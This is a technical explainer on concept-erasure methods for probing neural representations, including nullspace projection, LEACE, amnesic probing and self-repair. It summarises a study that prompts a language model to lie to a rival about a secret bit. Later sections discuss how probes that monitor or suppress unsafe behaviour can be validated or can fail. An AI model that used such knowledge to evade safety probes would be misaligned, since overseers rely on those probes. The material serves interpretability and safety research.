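Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove that this loop can remove more than it needs to. Let the rows of *X* be the representations and let *y* list the values of the quantity. In linear regression, the loop removes the direction of the best probe, (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*. Removing only *X*ᵀ*y*, the direction along which the representation covaries with the quantity, would have been enough. The two directions generally differ, and every unnecessary removal destroys other information. Their method trains a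 projection of fixed size and a probe against each other, so that the projection has to prevent the best linear probe, and not only the most recent one, from recovering the quantity.

### A formula that defeats every linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the loop with a formula. The formula relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the quantity. For a quantity with several classes, this condition is equivalent to every class having the same average representation.

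If all classes have the same mean representation, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error. Its average loss is at least as high as it would be if each representation were replaced by its class mean, and the probe would then receive the same input every time. If the means differ, a linear probe can use the difference to predict the class.

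Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representation *X*, and let *C* hold the covariances between the representation and the quantity. The LEACE map is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*X*]).

The matrix *W* = (√Σ)⁺ rescales the centred representation so that it has equal variance in every direction in which it varies. *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of *WC*, so it picks out the part that covaries with the quantity. *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the map subtracts the result from *x*. This map moves the representations the least, in mean squared distance, of all maps of the form *Ax* + *b* that bring the covariance to zero.

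In the two-copy example, all four entries of Σ are 1 and *C* = (1, 1). The representation varies only along *u* = (1, 1)/√2, so *W*⁺*PW* reduces to *uu*ᵀ. The map therefore gives (*y*, *y*) − (*y*, *y*) = (0, 0), which removes both copies in one step. Checking the covariance can also reveal an incomplete removal without training a new probe. Zeroing only the first coordinate leaves a covariance of (0, 1), so some linear probe can still predict *y*.

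The guarantee covers one site only, and the quantity can reappear in later layers.

### Why the number of removed directions is not a number of copies

The number of rounds that iterative nullspace projection takes is not a reliable measure of how widely a network spreads a quantity. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this number can change even when the information in the representation does not. They point to recent research on video models that interprets tens of removed directions as a sign that a quantity is widely spread.

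Suppose a representation holds a quantity *s* and an independent quantity *n*, each with a variance of one. In the coordinates (*s*, *n*), the best linear probe for *s* has weights (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, *n*), so the count of removed directions is one.

If we now add *n* to the first coordinate, the representation becomes (*s* + *n*, *n*). No information has been lost, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers *s*, and the next layer could undo the change by adjusting its weights. But the best probe now has weights (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves only the part along (1, 1), which is proportional to *s* + 2*n*. A new probe can still predict 20% of the variance in *s* from this, so the loop runs a second round, which deletes everything, including *n*. The count is now two, although zeroing the first coordinate alone would have left (0,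 *n*) and removed *s* completely.

In the same case, LEACE removes *s* while losing less other information. It estimates *s* by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, then subtracts that estimate from the first coordinate. The result is (*n*, *n*), which fully preserves *n* and contains no information about *s*.

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of removed dimensions rises from one to two for any non-zero amount of *n* in the first coordinate. If the probe predicts two quantities at once and the loop removes both of its directions each time, the number rises from two to four. In their simulation with eight dimensions, removing a two-dimensional quantity required removing two directions in the original coordinates. When they stretched and mixed the coordinates, it required removing all eight in each of 200 versions.

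Jin and colleagues also tested V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, on whether a hand in a photograph is touching an object. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Before any removal, new probes scored 0.822 in both the original and the mixed coordinates. After the loop had removed ten directions, new probes averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the mixed ones. The mixed coordinates gave the higher score in all 25 comparisons.

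The count is therefore weak evidence of how many copies a representation contains. For example, the representation (*y*, *y*) has two copies, but the loop finishes in one round if its probe weights them evenly. Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a count also state the distance measure, the probe's loss and penalty, the sample and the stopping rule, because the count depends on all of them.

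### Leftovers from small samples

A new probe can also succeed because the researcher estimated the removed direction imprecisely. Jin and colleagues generated data with 1,024 dimensions in which a single coordinate determines the label, so removing one direction is enough. They estimated that direction as the difference between the class means and projected it out. A new probe still scored 0.881 when they used 100 examples for the estimate, but only 0.572 when they used 8,000. The probe was using the part of the direction that the estimate had missed, which could be mistaken for a second copy of the information.

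The same thing happened with real images. When LEACE was estimated from 100 examples, hand contact was still readable with a score of 0.876. With 6,000 examples, the score fell to 0.647, which is still 0.147 above chance. That remainder may come from further estimation error or from something else, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Using the same examples to estimate the removal and to train the new probe can make a quantity look gone when it isn't. Removing the difference between the class means makes the means exactly equal on those examples, so a linear probe trained on them has nothing to learn and scores exactly 0.5 on other inputs, whatever information remains. Jin and colleagues avoid this by splitting the examples into three groups, one to estimate the removal, one to train the new probe and one to score it. They also keep images from the same video in the same group,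 since near-duplicates across groups would inflate the score.

### Quantities that survive linear erasure

A representation can have zero covariance with a quantity and still contain information about it. Suppose the entries of a representation (*s*₁, *s*₂) are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the quantity is their product, *q* = *s*₁*s*₂. The covariance of *s*₁ with *q* is the average of *s*₁²*s*₂, which equals the average of *s*₂, or zero, and the same holds for *s*₂. No linear probe can do better than chance, and LEACE leaves the representation unchanged because there is no covariance to remove. But |*s*₁ + *s*₂| − 1 equals *q* in all four cases, and a network can compute this expression with two hidden units. A refit check with a linear probe would therefore pass even though all the information is still present.

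In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B had to infer a bit from a prompt. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first is shorter. The bit depends on which queue is longer and on whether the prompt defines 1 as the first queue being longer or shorter, and neither fact alone reveals it. At layers 8 and 16, linear probes read both facts with an AUROC of 1.000, but probes for the bit itself scored 0.442 and 0.530. In later layers, a probe could read the bit perfectly. A linear erasure of the bit at layer 8 would have removed almost nothing, even though the layer already held both facts needed to work it out.

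One response is to erase nonlinear features as well. A kernel method trains a linear probe on a much larger set of features computed from the representation. With a quadratic kernel, these features include *s*₁*s*₂, so a linear probe can read the product and a linear method can erase it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) remove one direction in this larger space, then train a small network to produce a representation in the original space that matches the result.

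They tested this on GloVe, a set of vectors that each represent a word, by erasing information about whether a word is male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, probes with every kernel predicted the bias with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, a probe with the same kernel and settings as the erasure reached between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But probes that differed from the erasure could still predict the bias. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe with the same settings reached 59% and one with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% after every version of the erasure.

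The edit did little damage to other information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 afterwards. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, which makes it impractical beyond a few hundred, so Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues approximated the larger space with 1,024 features.

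Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection to make the whole distribution of representations the same for every class, whereas LEACE equalises only the means. If the distributions matched exactly, no probe of any kind could tell the classes apart. The researcher chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. In the version below, LEACE first removes the linear information and the trained projection then removes the rest. The data are short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, and the probes are neural networks.

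| Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 50 dimensions, gender is almost unreadable, but occupation predictions have also lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Some of this loss is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated in the data. The rest comes from the limits of projection. A projection can hide *s*₁*s*₂ from every probe only by deleting *s*₁ or *s*₂ entirely, although neither alone carries any information about the product.

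The method must also compare every pair of examples in a batch, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 examples for gender, or more than 33 million pairs per batch, although one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory was enough. Matching distributions on a finite sample is only approximate, so their results support a claim only about the neural networks they tested.

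### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure can fail by leaving some of the quantity behind or by damaging other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the two failures separately. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the representation of the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes the representation of other properties.

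Their task was to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other was whether the noun just before the gap, "keys", is singular or plural, which should not affect the verb. They trained validation probes for both properties on 40% of the sentences, trained the probes used for the interventions on another 40%, and tested on the rest. They balanced the validation probes' training data so that the two properties were independent. Otherwise, a probe for one could have relied partly on the other.

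For an intervention that removes a property with *k* possible values, completeness is

1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × *δ*,

where *δ* is the total variation distance between the validation probe's output and a uniform distribution. With two values, *δ* is how far the probability of either value is from 0.5. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the removal, *δ* is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

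A counterfactual intervention is instead meant to replace the value with a different one, such as singular with plural. Its completeness is 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the distance between the validation probe's output and complete certainty about the new value. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, *δ* is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

To compute selectivity, they divide the change the intervention causes in the validation probe's output for the other property by the largest possible change, then subtract the result from 1. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. It is low if either is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores low despite being perfectly selective.

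Canby and colleagues compared two linear removal methods, including iterative nullspace projection, with four counterfactual methods, three of them nonlinear. In every layer of BERT, all the counterfactual methods were more complete and more reliable than the removal methods, but no method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did better in early and middle layers, and the linear ones in later layers. More reliable methods also had larger effects on the model's answers, which suggests that the reliability measure tracks something the model uses. The researchers tested only one model and two properties, each with two values.

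Counterfactual methods have an advantage in completeness, but they may leave just as much of the old value behind. Suppose an intervention changes (*y*, *y*) to (−3*y*, *y*), and the validation probe averages the two coordinates. The probe confidently outputs the new value, −*y*, so completeness is high. But the second coordinate still holds the old value, and a new probe could recover it perfectly. To score well, a counterfactual intervention only has to outweigh the old value in the validation probe's output, while a removal has to eliminate every copy that the probe reads.

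Canby and colleagues train their validation probes on unedited representations and do not retrain them, so the probes can miss a remaining copy of a property. In the two-copy example, the removal would appear complete to a probe that read only the first coordinate. One reason to keep probes fixed is that, as Canby and colleagues point out, explaining an existing model requires knowing whether it already uses a property, not whether it could be fine-tuned to do so. The model's later layers don't adapt to an edit either. But a fixed probe may weigh the copies differently from those layers, so it can't replace the refit check for testing whether another copy exists.

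### A null result without a working removal

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows why the refit check has to come before any conclusion from unchanged behaviour. In its main experiments, a prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B still answered allies correctly every time after the direction found by a truth probe was removed. On its own, this would suggest that the model does not use the bit's representation at that site.

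But a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly. The study then used iterative nullspace projection to remove more directions at two of the model's 42 layers. The table gives the new probe's AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is higher, because a probe that ranks every example the wrong way round also reveals the bit.

| Directions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
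| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model's answers to allies hardly changed in any of these conditions. They were correct every time, except with eight directions removed at layer 24, where 99.8% were correct.

The study had set 0.600 as the highest score it would accept as a successful removal. At layer 24, no removal came close to this limit. At layer 32, removing two directions met it by 0.0004, and removing four also met it. But the limit was higher than the study's chance baseline, which was about 0.58 at layer 32. The study calculated this baseline by shuffling the labels 20 times, training a probe each time and taking the 95th percentile of the scores. Every score in the table is above the baseline, so the bit remained at least partly readable after every removal.

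The baseline is a high percentile of scores that count whichever ranking is better, so random variation in a finite sample is enough to raise it above 0.5. Training the probes on only 420 examples with 3,584 dimensions may have raised it further, but the study did not separate the two effects. Having too few examples did weaken the removal. When the study first estimated the two directions at layer 32 from fewer examples than dimensions, the new probe scored 0.727, and the score fell to 0.600 with 4,000 examples.

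The rise in the probe score at layer 24, from 0.913 after removing four directions to 0.997 after removing eight, is also suspicious. If the eight directions include the first four, removing the extra directions cannot add information, so an ideal probe could not score higher afterward. The increase therefore probably results from training the probes on limited data, and the lower scores may understate how much of the bit was left.

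The unchanged answers could mean that the model does not use the bit at these layers, or that it uses what the removals left behind, so the study treats the result as uninterpretable. Replacing the whole activation with one from an ally's prompt flipped the model's answers to rivals, so later layers use something at this position. But the replacement also changes the information about who is asking, so it does not show that those layers use the bit.

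## Testing whether the prediction draws on what remains

A new probe may still recover a quantity after the feature is removed, even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Four interventions help test whether it does: removing only the feature, keeping only the feature, swapping only everything outside the feature, and erasing the quantity from the whole representation.

### A second copy that is right 80% of the time

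Suppose the second copy in the two-copy example is imperfect. The representation is (*y*, *y*′), where *y*′ equals *y* on 80% of inputs and −*y* on the rest. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the intact network is still always right.

The relative drop is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that an intervention removes, or (accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − chance). In the table, *s* is the second coordinate of an input with the opposite label, so it equals −*y* on 80% of inputs.

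| Intervention | Score | Accuracy | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7*y* + 0.3*y*′ | 100% | 0 |
| Remove the feature | 0.3*y*′ | 80% | 0.4 |
| Keep only the feature | 0.7*y* | 100% | 0 |
| Swap the complement | 0.7*y* + 0.3*s* | 100% | 0 |
| Remove the feature and swap the complement | 0.3*s* | 20% | 1.6 |
| Set both coordinates to zero | 0 | 50% (guessing) | 1 |

The 0.4 measures only how much worse the complement does as a substitute for the feature. It is not the share of the prediction that depends on the feature, because the feature alone supports every prediction.

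Keeping only the feature gives a perfect result but reveals nothing about the second copy. Swapping the complement doesn't change any predictions either, but it lowers the average score in favour of the right label from 0.88 to 0.52, so researchers should record scores as well as accuracy. Removing the feature and swapping the complement together gives the clearest evidence, because the predictions then follow the swapped copy and accuracy falls to 20%.

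If the weights are 1 and 0 instead, the complement is still readable but the network doesn't use it, so removing the feature reduces its accuracy to chance. The refit check cannot distinguish this network from the first.

Each test also needs a comparison with removing random subspaces of the same dimension, because removing a large subspace damages a network whichever subspace it is. Removing *k* random directions from a *d*-dimensional representation reduces the squared length of any vector by a fraction *k*/*d* on average. In a 768-dimensional representation, that is about 0.1% for one direction and a third for 256 directions.

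### Removing one direction and erasing the whole quantity

Jiang compared single-direction ablation with erasure on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of bits and reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S₃, it follows a sequence of moves that rearrange three objects and reports which of the six possible arrangements the objects are in. In Dyck-2, it reads two types of bracket and reports how deeply they are nested, up to a depth of ten.

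Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state through the sequence instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Each network had four layers and 128-dimensional representations. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of network and task four times, for a total of 60 runs.

Removing the direction a probe had found barely affected the accuracy of a new probe. For Mamba on Parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

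In the main results, the relative drop in task accuracy after this removal is between 0 and 0.049 on Parity and S₃. An appendix gives conflicting figures for Parity of 0.19 for Mamba and 0.32 for the transformer. With either set of figures, reading a small drop as a lack of dependence would underestimate how much these networks relied on the quantity.

Jiang then ran iterative nullspace projection with a limit of 100 directions. Deleting those directions from the network as it ran caused relative drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten Parity and S₃ combinations. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.039.

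| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Drop for random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₃, transformer | 96 on average | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 on average | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

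In eight of the ten Parity and S₃ combinations, the tested layer was the network's last and the quantity was the answer the network had to give, so removing it completely was bound to ruin the predictions. Because the right result is known in advance, these combinations are a good check of the method, which single-direction ablation fails and erasure mostly passes. For the same reason, we learn little from them about how the networks work.

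One Mamba run on Parity appears to contradict this. Removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, close to chance, but did not hurt the network's performance. Jiang describes this run as the only case in which a completed linear erasure had no effect on the task. Since the network computes its output from this last layer, the layer must still have encoded the parity in a form that the probes did not detect.

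The LSTM on Parity shows the opposite mismatch. After 100 removals, a new probe could still read the parity with 86% accuracy, but the network did barely better than guessing. Its output step could not use the information that remained.

The effect of removing random directions also depends on the task. Removing 100 random directions out of 128 leaves about 22% of the squared length of any signal, which was enough for the LSTM to tell odd from even. The same removal did a lot of damage to the transformer on Dyck-2, where it has to distinguish 11 depths. Removing 32 directions gives a fairer comparison for that task, with a relative drop of 0.829 for the probe's directions and 0.038 for random ones.

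Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-dimensional representations, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M. On Parity, removing up to 256 directions gave relative drops of 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while removing random subspaces gave drops of 0.024 and 0.013. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was also partial, since only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck-2 reached chance before the 256-direction limit. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. This assumes that the removed directions held nothing else the models used.

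Removing only the probe's direction from Mamba-130M on Parity had reduced performance by 0.02%. This is partly because of how researchers calculate the direction. They often train a probe on coordinates rescaled to equal variance, then divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original scale. This gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In Mamba-130M, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so removing it removed very little. Jiang interprets a single-direction result only if the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

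The layer where a probe reads a quantity best may also not be the layer where removing its direction reduces performance most. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy in Mamba-130M peaked at 99.0% in the last layer, where removing the direction reduced performance by 0.7%. The largest drop, 46%, came from removing it four layers earlier.

### Probes that cover every copy

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues had already shown in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) how redundancy can hide a model's use of information. In their version of the two-copy example, a probe learns to decode one copy of a sentence's grammatical structure, while the model's later layers use the other. An edit guided by the probe leaves the output unchanged, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

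To look for such redundancy in BERT, they estimated how much its fourth-layer representations revealed about each word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first half of the representation carried about 3.2 bits, the second half 3.8 bits, and the whole 3.9 bits, so either half was nearly as informative as both together. The estimates come from a neural network trained to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information, so they are good evidence of heavy overlap but don't measure it exactly.

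To solve this, they trained probes with dropout, which sets a random subset of the probe's inputs to zero in each training batch. A probe that relies on one copy of the information fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so it learns to use the others too. After training, they turned dropout off and adjusted the model's representation until the probe's output matched a different parse of the sentence.

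One test used a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, with prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" At layer 2, edits guided by ordinary probes shifted the answer probabilities by at most 2%, while edits guided by probes trained with half of their inputs dropped shifted them by about 20%. Edits towards the two parses moved the answer in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would not do. Probe accuracy doesn't explain the larger effect either, since dropout made the probes slightly less accurate.

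Tucker and colleagues also improved the model's answers by editing its representations towards the correct parse. On a small validation set, the best F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) at layer 4 was 73.4 with ordinary probes and 75.8 with dropout probes. The gain is modest, but accidental damage is a less likely explanation for an improvement than for a loss.

In two other versions of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the models' probabilities by more than 1% at any dropout rate. These models gave the same answer to every ambiguous prompt, which left little room to detect an effect. But one of them scored 99% on a separate set of syntactically tricky examples, and editing its representations towards the correct parse did not noticeably change that score. This makes it more plausible that the model was not using the syntax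 the probes could decode.

### Amnesic probing and what large erasures remove

Erasing every copy also risks erasing other information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the test that Jiang later adapted. They erased a property with iterative nullspace projection, then measured how much worse the model did at its own task. They applied the test to BERT's final representation, and the task was to predict a word visible in the input, which BERT did correctly 94% of the time.

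BERT apparently did not use one property that a probe could detect. The probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After the erasure, new probes did no better than that guess, but BERT's word predictions were just as accurate as before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure.

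For other properties, the method removed most of the representation. Erasing grammatical relations, such as subject and object, took 738 of 768 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%. *LEACE* objects that damage this extensive is hard to attribute to the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues more generally that probe-based removal is an unreliable way to test whether a classifier uses a concept. Elazar and colleagues had themselves warned that probes can rely on anything correlated with the property.

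Iterative nullspace projection can mislead when a representation contains an imperfect copy of the feature. Suppose a different network has the same representation, (*y*, *y*′), but its task is to output *y*′, which it reads from the second coordinate. A researcher runs the procedure to test whether the network uses *y*. The first probe reads *y* from the first coordinate, so the procedure removes that coordinate. A new probe then reads *y* from the second coordinate with 80% accuracy, so the procedure removes that one too. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although it never used the first coordinate.

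LEACE would instead leave (0, *y*′ − 0.6*y*), where 0.6 is the covariance between *y* and *y*′. The second entry always has the same sign as *y*′, so this network stays at 100%. But the same edit can be too weak for the original network, which predicts *y* with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Its score would also have the sign of *y*′, so it would still be right 80% of the time. LEACE's guarantee covers a linear probe's average loss but not its accuracy.

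*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the BERT experiment with erasure methods that alter the representations less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average representation and the average of the others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions.

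| Erasure | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nullspace projection, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| Nullspace projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

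In the repeat, removing random directions did more damage than nullspace projection for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The gentler methods always did more damage than removing random directions, but much less than the original study had found. For grammatical relations, the loss was 87 percentage points in the original study, compared with 15 for mean projection and 7 for LEACE.

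Even the two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, give effects that differ by a factor of two, although new probes scored 14.3% after both. Either mean projection damaged other information, or LEACE left some of the property in a form BERT could use. It is therefore much clearer that the effect exists than how large it is.

Both studies also gave the damaged model the true labels as extra inputs and retrained its output step. If the erasure removed only the property, this should restore performance. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87% after nullspace projection and to about 97% after either gentler method. The labels and retraining also help an undamaged model, by 3 to 4 points according to Elazar and colleagues, so a fair target for full recovery is 97% to 98% rather than the original 94%.

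### Keeping only the feature

Small removals have the opposite weakness, because they can leave the model's behaviour unchanged even when that behaviour depends on the quantity. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They chose examples in which the answer depends on exactly two features. One is how two nouns are related, for instance whether one is more general than the other. The other is whether the surrounding sentence reverses the direction of the inference, as a negation does.

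In one model, erasing either feature lowered probe accuracy by at least 40 percentage points but changed task accuracy by less than 0.1 points. When the answer itself was erased, the accuracy of new probes fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. This erasure was made in the final representation, from which the model computes its answer, so the answer must still have been there. As in Jiang's Mamba run, the new probes had missed information that the model could still use.

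Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions that successive probes had found. Accuracy rose sharply as they added directions for the answer, the relation between the nouns, or the two features combined. It rose more slowly for the direction of the inference, not much faster than for random directions.

Some sets of only three random directions matched the full model, while others did far worse. Comparing the feature with a single random subspace can therefore hide a real effect or make a weak one look strong, so researchers need to compare it with the spread of results over many random subspaces.

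### Swapping only the complement

A complement can also reveal a quantity merely because the two are correlated in the data. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language model that uses the verb "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular, and "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural. The part of the representation that encodes the choice of verb then carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the information there is about number. A new probe would recover number perfectly from that part, even though a different part encodes number itself.

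The test breaks the correlation between the feature and its complement by combining the complement from one text with an independently chosen feature from another, then running the model's output step on the result. If the complement still affects whether the predicted verb is singular or plural, on average over many features, the model is using it.

They report two ratios, both of which would be 1 for a feature that isolates the information. The erasure ratio is one minus the share of the original information that the complement still provides. The encapsulation ratio is the share that the feature provides when the complement varies at random.

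| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of English verbs, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Number of English verbs, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Grammatical gender in French, a French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average over all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 |

On average, then, the complement still provided 36% of the information. Guerner and colleagues found the features with LEACE and could not tell whether correlations had caused LEACE to misidentify them or the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

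This test can miss a weaker copy that the feature overrides. In the example with the 80% copy, the feature determines the predicted label regardless of the complement it is paired with. If a researcher counted only predicted labels, both ratios would equal 1, even though the complement alone can support 80% accuracy. Guerner and colleagues use the model's probabilities, which would reflect some of the copy's influence. Removing the feature before swapping the complement would reveal the rest.

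### Checking a safety probe by removing its direction

These results are relevant to a proposed check for probes that monitor or control unsafe behaviour in language models. Researchers usually validate such a probe by confirming that its direction detects the behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. The proposal adds a necessity check, which a probe passes only if removing its direction makes the behaviour rarer.

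This check can catch a probe that detects a behavior from information the model doesn't use to produce it. Suppose the requests a model refuses also tend to be more formal. The difference between the average representations of refused and accepted requests might then mostly encode formality. A probe built from that difference would detect refusals well, but removing its direction would leave the model refusing as before.

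A probe can also fail the check when its direction encodes something the model uses, as either coordinate in the original two-copy example would. Removing one direction from Mamba-130M barely affected its performance on Parity, while erasing up to 256 directions eliminated most of it. Even when one direction fails, another single direction at that layer might pass, because removing a direction that weights both copies equally can remove both.

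If the behaviour becomes rarer, and random directions don't have the same effect, the check shows that the model is sensitive to that direction. But the complement may still produce the behaviour on other inputs, as it does on 80% of inputs in the example with the imperfect copy. This matters most to a developer who plans to suppress a dangerous behaviour by deleting the direction.

The check becomes easier to interpret if researchers run the refit check first:

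| New probe | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still reads the quantity | The model may be using what remains, or may not need the quantity here | The model is sensitive to the direction, but the complement may still support the behaviour |
| No longer reads it | The model may not need the quantity here, unless the probe missed a usable form or later layers made up for the loss | The model probably needs the quantity here, unless the removal also took correlated information |

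## Allowing for later layers that make up for a removal

A prediction can survive the removal of a feature for at least three reasons:

- The same layer holds another copy of the information, as in the two-copy example.
- The information is also somewhere the removal did not reach, such as at another position in the text, and a later layer brings it back.
- Later components change their output once the feature is gone, and the change makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

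A refit check at the removal site can only find a copy there. To detect anything else, researchers have to follow the computation into later layers.

### Direct effect and self-repair

A transformer normalises, or rescales, its final residual stream and then computes a score for each possible next word. If the scaling factor stays fixed, each component adds its own amount to the score of the right word. That amount is the component's direct effect.

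*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In the paper's example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. But the score falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

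This is a net figure for everything after the head. If one later component relied on the head and lost 0.1 as a result, the others must have gained 0.4.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads, and the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier research had identified as backups, increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues repeated the removal but held the eight backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore caused at least part of the repair.

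Ablating heads one at a time can miss a backup head, because a backup may do very little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the unaltered model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the unaltered model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the response depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, using disturbances of the same size as the removed block's output but unrelated to what the block computed. On other mechanisms, however, the ranking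 by Gong and colleagues agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation on a larger scale when they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model was completing 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. For layer 23 of 32, the compensation was nearly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect, and a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the reason models learn backups.

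The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, and in some cases another attention layer did contribute more after the removal. But McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and that they lower it less when the attention layer that raises it is missing. At layer 23, this smaller reduction accounted for almost all of the compensation.

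### Normalisation and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in models from several families. Self-repair was common but erratic. A model could make up for almost all of the loss of a head on one word and very little of it on the next, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

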